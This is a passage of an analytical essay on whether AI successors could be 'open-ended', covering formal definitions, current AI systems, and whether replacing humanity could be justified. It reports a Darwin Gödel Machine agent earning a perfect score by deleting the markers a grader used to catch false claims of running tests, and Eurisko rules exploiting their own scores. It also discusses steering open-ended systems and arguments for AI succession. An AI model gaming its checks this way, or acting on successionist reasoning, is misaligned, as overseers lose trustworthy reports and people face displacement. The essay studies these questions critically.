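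Separate scores are useful because the qualities don't always increase together. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) found that novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely coupled. But anyone who wants a single ranking must then decide how much complexity makes up for a loss of variety. The shuffling successor needn't face this trade-off, because each new favourite number adds to change, novelty and ecology, and longer numbers take more information to store. The number 4,017 takes 12 bits, and the billionth favourite would take about 30, so the successor's complexity would keep rising indefinitely, though very slowly.

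### Surprising, yet learnable

Hughes and colleagues replaced lists of qualities with a definition in terms of prediction. An observer watches a system produce a sequence of things. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be how badly the observer predicts item *T* after seeing only the first *t* items, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

> **Novelty:** for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T′* > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
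>
> **Learnability:** for every *T* and all *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Under this definition, however much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come, but seeing more always improves the observer's predictions. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student reading another laboratory's papers. Later papers surprise the student more than earlier ones, but reading the earlier ones makes the later ones easier to predict. The paper also states the definition in terms of compression. Things further in the future take longer to describe, and a longer history shortens the description.

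This handles randomness much better than counting does. A television showing pure noise is learnable, because a viewer gets better at estimating the odds, but it stops being novel once the viewer knows them. If somebody keeps switching it to channels with arbitrary new odds, it stays surprising, but watching earlier channels doesn't help with the next one.

The definition also rules out the simplest shuffling successor, the one that breeds devotees of 4,017, then 4,018, then 4,019. Anyone can predict the next one. But suppose it tosses a coin each time, and the next creature's favourite number is one higher or one lower than the last. After *t* creatures, the best guess for creature *T* is the current number, and the average squared error is exactly *T* − *t*. The table compares this with a fair die, for an observer who guesses the average of the rolls so far:

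| Sequence | Error on item 200, after seeing 10 | Error on item 200, after seeing 190 | Error on item 1,000, after seeing 190 | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls of a die | 3.21 | 2.93 | 2.93 | No, not novel |
| 4,017, 4,018, 4,019 and so on | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, not novel |
| One up or one down, by coin toss | 190 | 10 | 810 | Yes |

The coin-tossing successor meets both conditions forever. A defender could have the observer predict odds instead of numbers, and score only the gap between the predicted odds and the true ones. An observer who knew about the coin would then make no error, so the sequence would no longer meet both conditions. But measuring that gap requires knowing the true odds, and nobody will know them for an alien successor.

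Hughes and colleagues also reply that the interesting features are those the observer decides to learn about, and that the choice of ℓ expresses this decision. If the observer records only that each creature loves some number, every creature looks the same and nothing new ever happens. That gives the verdict most people want, but only because the observer has already decided that it doesn't matter which number a creature loves.

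The novelty condition also sets no minimum size for the increase in surprise, so a successor whose works grew harder to predict by ever smaller fractions of a per cent would still meet it.

### An urn that keeps growing

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced the *adjacent possible*, which *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018) explains as everything one step away from what exists. A babbling infant has only a few words in its adjacent possible. Because this space includes only what is one step away, it can grow as new things come to exist.

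The physicist Francesca Tria and her colleagues modelled this growth in *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013). An urn holds balls of different colours. At each step:

1. Draw a ball at random and write down its colour.
2. Put it back with ρ more balls of the same colour, so that familiar things become more likely.
3. If nobody has drawn that colour before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a brand-new colour.

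After *n* draws with *D* different colours, the urn contains about ν*D* colours that are still waiting, and *D* is small compared with *n* when ν is less than ρ. The chance that the next draw is new is then about ν*D*/ρ*n*, which gives the growth law

> *D*(*n*) ∝ *n*^(ν/ρ), for ν < ρ.

If ν is half of ρ, the number of colours grows with the square root of the number of draws. A hundred times as many draws give ten times as many colours, so new ones become rarer over time but never stop appearing. If ν is larger than ρ, new colours arrive at a steady rate.

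The third step matters because the number of colours grows slowly without it. In an older model by Fred Hoppe, new colours can appear, but none leads to others. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) notes that the number of colours in this model grows only logarithmically. With his simplest settings, a million draws produce about 14 colours, and a hundred million produce about 19.

This is the nearest thing in the literature to the expansion criterion's idea of widening, because each novelty brings more things within reach. But the growth law is a weak test, because randomly typed text also produces new "words" at a rate that follows a power law, although no word leads to another. Tria and colleagues didn't think the growth law was enough either. To match real data, they extended the model so that a novelty makes related things more likely, and they checked how closely related events cluster.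 To apply that check to a successor, somebody would have to decide which of its inventions are related.

### How the definitions rank the successors

The table applies each approach in its usual form. The last column simply counts different things and looks at how the count grows.

| System | Activity statistics | MODES | Hughes and colleagues | Growing count of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number source | No activity beyond luck | Nothing lasts, so nothing scores | Not novel | Fastest possible growth, if the numbers have enough digits |
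| Closed game, such as Go | Bounded, because strategies run out | Scores fade eventually | Open-ended for a human expert, for a time | Levels off, very late |
| Biological evolution | Unbounded, on the fossil record | Depends on which organisms we sample | Open-ended for an observer who can learn from earlier species | Keeps growing |
| Happiness successor | New activity stops | Stops changing | Not novel | Levels off at once |
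| Inventive successor | Unbounded, if its works last | High on all four | Open-ended for observers who can keep up | Keeps growing |
| Shuffling successor | Unbounded, if every number is a kind | Keeps scoring, with complexity rising slowly | Depends on what the observer predicts | Keeps growing, one kind per creature |

Every approach rules out the happiness successor, which we could have done without formulas, but none reliably rules out the shuffling successor unless someone first classifies its products as alike.

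None of these measures takes welfare into account either. If we replaced every artwork the inventive successor makes with a new torture that is just as lasting, complex and hard to predict, all its scores would stay the same. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, an observer could choose to predict only how much the successor's subjects suffer, but then a torturer whose victims suffered in ever more surprising yet learnable ways would count as open-ended.

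### Whose surprise?

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the role of the observer with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find every design new but can't learn the principles behind the designs. An alien with vast knowledge of aeronautics understands each design but is never surprised. The system is open-ended for a student of engineering, who is both surprised and able to learn.

The paper treats human observers as pre-eminent, particularly for safety. It gives the example of the Go program AlphaZero, which stops being open-ended for an average player once its play becomes too strange for that player to learn from. The inventive successor would likewise stop being open-ended for human observers once they could no longer understand its works, whereas they could follow the coin-tossing successor indefinitely. So if humans judge, the inventive successor that the criterion's supporters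 want may fail after a few centuries, while the coin-tossing one they find worthless passes.

The successor could judge itself instead. Hughes and colleagues allow this in principle and compare it to a person having a series of "Eureka moments". But they require the observer to fix ℓ in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore what the system produces and make up its own novel and learnable sequence. A successor that already knows itself can hardly meet this requirement.

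A third option is an ideal observer. Hughes and colleagues suggest that all "reasonable" observers might eventually agree if they made predictions using something like *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every program that fits the evidence and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can do this exactly. More importantly, two observers can agree on every prediction and still disagree about which features are worth predicting.

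The older measures leave less room for argument only because their designers settle such questions beforehand. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* points out that we can gather statistics only for kinds of entity that we specify in advance. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) concludes that an open-ended system will eventually do things that no measure based on a model of its present behaviour can capture. For example, a measure designed 3.5 billion years ago to count species would have missed the later appearance of languages.

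### Inventing words and purposes

Two papers from 2026 focus on this problem. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) argues that the deepest advances introduce new concepts, such as number, entropy or gene, that let people state new answers. It calls the difficulty of inventing such concepts, and keeping them for later use, the *vocabulary gap*. The gap is hard to close by recombining existing concepts, just as rearranging familiar melodies doesn't give anyone the idea of musical notation.

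They propose two tests of whether a new concept π is worth having for a family of tasks. Let *L* be the length of the shortest solution to a task that a system can find within its search budget, or infinity if it can't find one.

- *Compression:* the cost of defining π, plus the total length of the solutions with π, is less than the total length without it.
- *Feasibility:* some tasks that were out of reach before become solvable.

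Suppose ten tasks each need a solution of 30 symbols, and a new concept takes 10 symbols to define but shortens each solution to 20. The total falls from 300 to 210. With only one task, the total stays at 30, so the concept saves nothing. The tests need slightly different sets of tasks, because the compression test is informative only for tasks that were already solvable. If even one task was impossible before, the old total is infinite and any finite total is smaller.

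These tests treat the shuffling successor more sensibly than counting does, because a devotion to 4,018 shortens nothing else. But they suit tools better than values. Someone who begins to care about wilderness for its own sake has gained no shortcut and may have more problems than before. A concept that made a thousand tortures easier to plan would also meet both tests.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that an open-ended system must revise its own purposes. Five of its seven authors work for a company, GaiaLogic, and much of the paper proposes how to design such systems. The argument starts from the claim that signals mean something only in relation to a purpose. A system with one fixed purpose attends to a limited set of signals, so its performance eventually levels off. Combining existing purposes with "and", "or"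 and "not" helps for a while, but ten signals, for example, can form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets. The paper therefore calls for the system to extend the language in which it states its purposes.

The method uses Kurt Gödel's result that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. When the system reaches such a statement, it can add either the statement or its negation as a new assumption. Either choice produces a consistent, stronger system with undecidable statements of its own, so the process can continue indefinitely.

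They also prove that no closed program with a fixed starting point could produce a history that keeps adding irreducibly new information:

1. A fixed program determines everything it will do. To specify its first *n* stages, we need only the program and the number *n*, which takes about *K* + 2 log₂ *n* bits for a program of *K* bits.
2. Suppose each stage adds at least *c* bits that nobody could work out from the earlier stages. Then *n* stages take at least *cn* bits.
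3. Since *cn* eventually exceeds *K* + 2 log₂ *n*, the program can't have produced them.

With a million-bit program and one new bit per stage, the limit comes after about a million stages. The proof is sound, but its assumption already includes most of the conclusion, because a closed program can't produce information it doesn't contain. The proof also doesn't distinguish wise systems from foolish ones. A system that tossed a coin at every undecidable statement would gain one irreducible bit per stage, enough to meet the weaker version of the condition that Hegelich and colleagues accept. They concede that a later system need not improve on an earlier one, and they leave the starting purpose open. It could be to preserve life, maximise knowledge or do something entirely different.

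### The verifier gap

Cao and Yang's second difficulty, the *verifier gap*, is about deciding which new concepts are worth keeping. Sometimes the standard is clear but slow to apply. For example, doctors know what it means for a drug to work, but finding out whether it does may take years. In the harder case, the new concept changes the standard, or its benefits lie in tasks that nobody can yet describe. People learned how useful entropy was through theories and technologies that they could not have listed when they first needed to judge the concept.

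This is a technical version of the expansion criterion's difficulty, which is that someone has to judge which new values are significant. If they judge by the old standard, they will tend to approve only what it can already express. For example, a forester who measures land by its timber will see a wilderness as unused timber. If they judge by the new standard, the new values will usually pass, even if the successor has come to value cruelty.

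Each approach has a precedent in AI research. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design, may rewrite any part of its own code, including its goals, but only after proving that the change is better by its existing standards. Hegelich and colleagues object that it must ignore every improvement it can't prove, however good. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, from around 1980, could revise its own rules of thumb, including rules about what was worth pursuing. According to Cao and Yang, some of its rules became parasites that exploited the scores meant to judge them. One rule reached the top score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

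Lenat's earlier program AM shows why an impression of novelty isn't enough either. It seemed to invent mathematical concepts by altering small programs, but Lenat later realised that much of its success came from the programming language, in which random alterations often corresponded to meaningful mathematics.

As remedies, Cao and Yang suggest that a system could use provisional tests, correct them against real outcomes as these arrive, and keep some apparently useless ideas long enough for a use to emerge. This is reasonable for drugs and physics, because a patient recovers or doesn't, whatever theory the doctor holds. With values, it is much less clear what would count as a real outcome. Agreement between separate civilisations would be some evidence, but a single successor has no other civilisation for comparison. Perhaps the nearest equivalent to a patient's recovery is a subject's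 own suffering. If a standard rates a life as excellent while the person living it is in agony and wants it to stop, that is good evidence against the standard.

Hegelich and colleagues require that each new system be able to represent its predecessor, so that it can still reason about where it came from. This has some value because it would stop a successor from forgetting human values. But the successor could accurately describe everything humans cared about and then reject all of it.

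### Can anyone steer an open-ended system?

The verifier gap is a practical problem for safety researchers. Ecoffet and colleagues asked whether people can control the creativity of open-ended systems productively and predictably. Productivity and predictability are in tension, because a developer who could foresee everything a system would produce would have little reason to run it, and tight constraints may block the strange intermediate steps that lead to useful results.

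*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) explains why standard methods for *alignment* (making AI systems act on human values) are poorly suited to open-ended systems. Those methods usually assume that a system optimises an explicit objective that people have written and can inspect and correct. An open-ended system has no such fixed objective. Its aims can change during its lifetime, and they may arise from interactions among several models, tools and environments rather than from any one part. Guidance that worked early on can stop working, so people must keep updating it.

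Hughes and colleagues list similar difficulties and treat solving them as a minimum specification for any open-ended system worth building. People need to understand at least part of what the system makes. They also need to direct it without ending its inventiveness, and how to do that is an unsolved problem. Without direction, the system might produce only obscure theorems or useless proteins. Hughes and colleagues suggest designing systems that teach their users and alert them to unexpected results. Governments must also choose between acting before they know enough and waiting until an undesirable technology has become entrenched.

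They also argue that open-endedness and safety support each other. If a system's products become too complex for people to follow, people can't oversee it, and it stops being open-ended for them because it is no longer learnable. So developers who want an open-ended system have a reason to keep it understandable. But this doesn't give the system itself a reason to stay understandable, and it could keep inventing things after people could no longer follow them, even if it no longer counted as open-ended.

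All this work assumes that people remain in charge and can keep correcting the system. After a handover, a successor would have to correct itself or follow limits that humans had written beforehand. Those limits could go out of date. For instance, a ban on suffering that listed pain, fear and grief might not cover a new mind's worst state, because its authors had no word for that state.

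## Do today's AI systems show this kind of open-endedness?

No AI system today decides how the future goes, but several produce programs, proofs and stories in large numbers, and researchers have begun to check how new and varied these are. A system can solve an important problem without adding much variety, and it can do both without forming any aim of its own, so solving problems, adding variety and forming aims each need separate evidence.

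### Answers to questions that people chose

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by a process modelled on natural selection:

1. A person describes a problem and supplies a simple program that solves it badly.
2. A language model takes some of the better programs so far and alters them.
3. An evaluator, which is another program, scores the new versions.
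4. The best versions become material for the next round.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. Anyone can confirm the result by working through the formula. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems, so the approach isn't tied to one company.

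People set AlphaEvolve's goals, and usually the standard for judging its results too. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining their requests because they kept discovering constraints they hadn't stated. AlphaEvolve keeps some variety in its stock of programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it can balance a program's score against features such as its length. As in novelty search, it keeps unusual programs because they may lead to higher scores later.

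The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described in 2025, applies a similar process to itself. It is a coding agent, a language model with tools for editing programs, and it edits its own code. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well or have few descendants. That agent changes its own code, and the new version joins the archive if it can still edit programs, even if it scores worse than its parent. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The gains were smaller when the researchers removed the archive, which is good evidence that keeping apparently poor variants helps.

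The researchers fixed the benchmark, the rules for choosing parents and the underlying language model, so the agents couldn't change them. In a side experiment, the researchers asked for agents that would stop falsely claiming to have run tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims. Much the same thing happened with Eurisko, which is a reason to doubt that an agent free to edit its own standard would improve it.

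### What has anyone checked in the 2026 mathematics release?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all came from a single agent responding to a single prompt.

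International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and chose which results were significant enough to publish. An independent advisory group of mathematicians helped decide how to release the findings but didn't endorse them. If each group of results solved one problem, the success rate would be about 9 per cent, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out the real rate without a list of the failures, which the mathematician Andrew Sutherland has requested.

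By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had been more careful in August, when it published ten results from an earlier model with complete Lean proofs (Quartz, 2026). Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the result is new.

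People have to check the rest, and some of it has already failed. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems. Infobae, citing Scientific American, reports that outside experts found the error.

Outside researchers have also tried OSVerify, an AI system that looks for mistakes in proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems, and that human experts confirmed the mistakes. The 11 may not all belong to the October release. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that the main conclusions survived revision, which supports Sutherland's expectation that most of the results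 will prove correct or repairable. In another case, OSVerify caught a mistake that 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed, so agreement among AI reviewers is weak evidence that a proof is right.

The importance of the results is harder to judge. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one of the 30 had a Lean proof. But one manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros where the real part exceeds 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated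 Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that this result didn't come from the usual procedure and that people edited the text for readability.

If results like this one hold up, the model has produced new and significant mathematics. We can be fairly confident about the significance because mathematicians had decided these problems were important long before a machine answered them. This also means the standard already existed, so the verifier gap hardly arises.

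New concepts would be stronger evidence of open-endedness than new answers. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) searched 38 of the 372 groups for new mathematical tools and lists many candidates, though it didn't independently check several of the headline proofs. It also found that some manuscripts rely on others that nobody has verified. This is a small sign that results are building on earlier ones, but a single batch can't show whether the model would keep producing new ideas for years.

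Hughes and colleagues also require that an observer be able to learn from what a system produces. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The paper did not meet this requirement for him, even if its proof is correct.

### Do the answers become more alike?

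In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests that have many good answers, such as asking for a motto for a social media page about success. They took 100 such requests from real conversations with a chatbot and gave each one 50 times to each of more than 70 language models. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Two answers with the same meaning have a similarity score near 1.

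When a model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models gave the same motto word for word, though both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors formed two main clusters when plotted, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

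Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that the two-cluster description was wrong. About 90 per cent of the answers mentioned a river, 3 per cent mentioned weaving, and the rest were spread over many other comparisons, which is arguably more uniform than two clusters.

Their main objection is that the original study had a poor standard of comparison. It compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to one question will be closer than that, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief:

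| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, in the original study | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by clustering | 61% | 32% |

Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. Some of it does not, because the original pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

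Neither study compared the models with people. Human writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and perhaps 50 people would give much the same answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid human writers but discarded it because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

They also found that rewording a request changes the measured variety a great deal. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of how many independent directions the answers spread in rose from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of distinct ideas, which gives more weight to common ideas than rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be chance. A measure of variety can more than triple without clear evidence of more ideas, and the shuffling successor has the same problem on a larger scale.

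Models could also narrow what people write. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in 2024 that readers found short stories more creative when the writers could ask GPT-4 for ideas, especially if the writers were less creative to begin with. But these stories were more alike than those of writers who worked alone.

In a 2025 experiment, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about cultural topics such as food and festivals. Half of them had an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences, and it often suggested pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite holiday. Indian participants wrote more like Americans when they used the AI.

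In a larger experiment, published the same year by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, more than 800 people thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing other ideas, and each person's ideas then became examples for later participants. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the ideas instead became more varied as a collection, though individual ideas were no more creative. The effect of AI on variety may therefore depend on whether it completes people's sentences or shows them ideas they wouldn't have thought of.

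The experimenters chose the tasks in all these studies, and readers or similarity measures judged the results. The experiments were too brief to show what happens to a literature after decades in which most writers use the same few models, and none measured whether people came to care about new things.

### Aims and standards of their own

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities reported in 2025 that language models have surprisingly consistent preferences. They repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked how often the preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all such triples, but for the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. The preferences of different models also became more alike as the models became more capable.

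This is some evidence that the answers aren't random. But the researchers wrote the list of outcomes and required a choice, so a model with no preference between two outcomes still had to pick one. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that models' answers to surveys of cultural values changed with the format of the questions, so one set of answers may not reflect a stable outlook.

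Consistency also doesn't show that a value is new. An actor who knows a part well can answer questions in character without adding any beliefs of his own. Different models learn from similar texts, so if Heylighen is right that models acquire preferences only from human text and training, we would expect their preferences to converge, as Mazeika and colleagues found.

*Values in the Wild* (2025), a study by Anthropic, lists 3,307 values that the company's model Claude expressed in about 308,000 real conversations. Most were familiar, such as clarity and professionalism. The method could hardly have identified new values, because another language model labelled them using ordinary words and would have put any value without a human name under the nearest existing one.

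To test how well models judge answers, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and compared them with ratings from language models and from reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. The machine ratings matched the human ones less well when people disagreed about an answer or found several answers about equally good. This mismatch may just come from models imitating human judgment poorly, so it isn't necessarily evidence of a new standard. A reward model that ranks one of several equally good answers above the others could also train models to give less varied answers.

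In 2025, Anthropic came closer to a test without a set goal by letting two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with little instruction. Nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness, and most then drifted into expressions of gratitude and spiritual unity, sometimes ending in emoji or silence. Nobody had asked for this or planned it. But the themes were old human ones, and the conversations settled down instead of moving on to something else, so the models behaved more like the happiness successor than the inventive one.

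The mathematics release may contain a better candidate. Several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because they doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of questions so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this, and it hasn't published the prompts. Even if the mathematicians are right, choosing a problem within mathematics is a smaller step than coming to value something that nobody valued before.

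Cao and Yang propose a more direct test of whether a system can invent a concept. Researchers would train a model on material that contains no mathematics, show it five apples, seven chairs and three people, and see whether it forms the idea of number and keeps using it. Cao and Yang say no current system would pass, but they report no experiment. They acknowledge that programs such as DreamCoder already turn patterns in their own solutions into reusable functions, though only with tasks and scoring rules that researchers supply.

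A similar test for values would be to remove every text that treats wilderness as good for its own sake from a model's training data, then see whether the model ever argues for protecting a marsh that is no use to anyone. Nobody seems to have tried this. It would be difficult because a single overlooked poem could convey the idea, and one success would show only that a model can reach a value that humans already hold.

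## Does the criterion favour replacing humanity or keeping it?

If a future AI passed such a test and kept coming to value things nobody had valued before, it would meet at least part of the expansion criterion, but that would not entitle it to replace us. The criterion sets a condition on successors without implying that there should be one, and humanity would also widen the range of powers, experiences and values if it kept developing new arts and concerns. The criterion also doesn't require anyone to die. Humans have powers, experiences and values, so a successor that killed them all would narrow the range before it had added anything. Whether its later additions could make up for that loss depends on how we compare the two.

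### What would diversity lose without us?

Economists have studied a similar problem with endangered species, since nobody can save them all. The economist Martin Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, built a measure of a collection's diversity from one kind of information, the distance (or dissimilarity) between each pair of members. It works like this:

1. A collection with one member scores 0.
2. To score a larger collection, remove one member and find its distance from the nearest member that remains.
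3. Add that distance to the score of the remaining collection.
4. Repeat this for each member that could be removed, and keep the highest total.

In symbols, V(*S*) = max [ V(*S* without *i*) + d(*i*, *S* without *i*) ], where the maximum runs over the members *i*.

Suppose two AI lineages are at distance 1 from each other, and humans are at distance 10 from both. The two AI lineages together score 1. Humans add 10, the distance to their nearest neighbour, so all three score 11. Losing humans would lower the score to 1, while losing one AI lineage would lower it only to 10. Humans count for more here only because they are further from the AI lineages than those lineages are from each other.

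These numbers are invented, and the real distances are hard to guess. Today's language models learn from human writing, so their descendants might be able to say much of what we can but feel very differently, if they feel anything.

Under this measure, a slight variant of humanity can add more to the score when an AI lineage also exists, which is strange. Suppose ordinary humans are at distance 10 from the AI lineage, and a lineage of altered humans is at distance 1 from ordinary humans and 11 from the AI. If only ordinary humans exist, adding the altered humans raises the score by 1. If the AI exists too, adding them raises it by 2, from 10 to 12.

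In *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe (2002) proposed a more general approach that avoids this by adding up the values of all the attributes that at least one member has. As long as no attribute has negative value, a newcomer never adds more value to a fuller collection, since more of its attributes may already be present. In the first example, we could give 10 to the attributes that only humans have, 9 to those the two AI lineages share, and 1 to those unique to each AI lineage. The total is 21, which falls to 11 without humans and to 20 without one AI lineage, so the losses are the same as before. We could also give no value to a talent for torture or a devotion to the number 4,017, but then we would have to judge each attribute.

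### When room is scarce

So far, humans and AIs have not competed for anything. Now suppose that the resources humans use could support 20 further AI lineages, each at distance 10 from every other lineage:

| Who exists | Weitzman's score |
|---|---|
| Humans and the two AI lineages | 11 |
| The two AI lineages and 20 new ones, but no humans | 201 |
| Humans and all 22 AI lineages, if there is room | 211 |

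If there is room for everyone, keeping humans gives the highest score. If there isn't, replacing them scores 190 more than keeping them.

Weitzman later studied scarcity directly, using a story recalled in Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019). Noah knows a flood is coming, but his ark can help only some species. In Weitzman's solution, Noah ranks each species by its distinctiveness plus its direct benefits, multiplied by how much the ark improves its chance of survival and divided by the room it needs. If every species is certain to survive on the ark and certain to die without it, a ranking by diversity alone would leave humans off first. They score 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, while each new lineage scores 10 and even the second of the two near-identical AI lineages scores 1.

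Counting direct benefits can reverse this. In *What to Preserve*, his 1993 paper on cranes, Weitzman says that nothing in the theory prevents adding them to the value of diversity. In this example, humans would need direct benefits of more than 190 to keep their place. Many people would say that several billion human lives are worth far more than that, but then the reason to keep humanity is the value of those lives rather than diversity.

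The same paper raises the difficulty of choosing the unit of analysis. I have treated humanity as one lineage, but if we count 100 human cultures, each at distance 2 from the others and 10 from the AIs, the world with humans scores 1 + 10 + 99 × 2 = 209, and keeping humanity scores higher than replacing it. But the successor could divide its own lineages into cultures too, so using smaller units doesn't reliably favour us.

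Whether room is scarce matters more. *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) cites estimates of 10¹¹ to 10¹² stars in the Milky Way and as many galaxies in the universe. Even if a successor could reach only a few billion galaxies, leaving the whole solar system to humans would reduce the stars available to it by less than one part in 10²⁰. Room is more likely to be scarce at the beginning, when the successor has only the Earth to work with and wants its factories, power stations and rockets here.

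### Accepting extinction

Some advocates accept that humans may die out. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist the succession. But his reason is that the succession is inevitable, not that new powers are valuable. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that it could be right to let humanity die out if artificial beings with better lives took its place. His argument depends on how well the new beings would live, so it applies equally to the happiness successor.

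An advocate of replacement who appeals to the expansion criterion has to argue that the successor would add more than humanity's disappearance would take away, and that it couldn't add as much if humans stayed. The second claim is hard to defend because humans need so little of the universe. A cautious humanity might forbid new kinds of mind, but that is at most a reason to limit its authority, not to end its existence.

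The opposite argument is that someone who cares about the range of what can exist should fear irreversible losses most. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the researcher Jan Kulveit points out that we don't fully understand consciousness, meaning or value, so replacing humanity might destroy things we haven't yet understood. He also thinks that humans, especially as a group, are far from the limits of their intelligence and wisdom. He would regard a handover chosen by a much wiser humanity after reflection as very different from one driven by competition.

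One reply is that a successor could store human genomes, books and brain scans, and bring humans back if it regretted losing them. But it could store only what it knew to be important. For example, people have recorded the words of many dead languages without recording the jokes their speakers found funny. A restored population would also have nobody to teach it how its ancestors lived, and restoring humans would not help the people who had died.

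Keeping humanity may also help guard against stagnation. Each human generation dies and leaves the world to people who are somewhat different, which has kept our values changing for a very long time without dissolving them. An AI that edits itself might manage this less well and fall into what Goertzel calls attachment or dissolution. If it destroyed humanity and then stopped developing, there might be nobody left to start again. The successor therefore has a reason to keep humans independent enough to contradict it, not just alive in a reserve.

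### Keeping Earth and sharing the rest

Baum and Owe propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for humans and other life on Earth, and devoting the rest of the accessible universe to whatever has the greatest moral value. This *Earth-Cosmos Binary* is their answer to the question of what humans should wish for from a genie that can rearrange everything within reach, subject to the laws of physics.

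Baum and Owe find the arguments against favouring a species merely for being that species "absolutely compelling". They instead defend preserving Earth as a compromise between people who want preservation and people who want the best possible use of matter. Each side could get nearly everything it asks for, and the two would have less reason to go to war over it. The compromise would also keep life on Earth if an AI misunderstood an instruction to maximise happiness and filled the galaxies with smiley faces. Baum and Owe admit that this protection fails if the AI doesn't leave Earth alone, and they consider the case for their proposal strong but not definitive.

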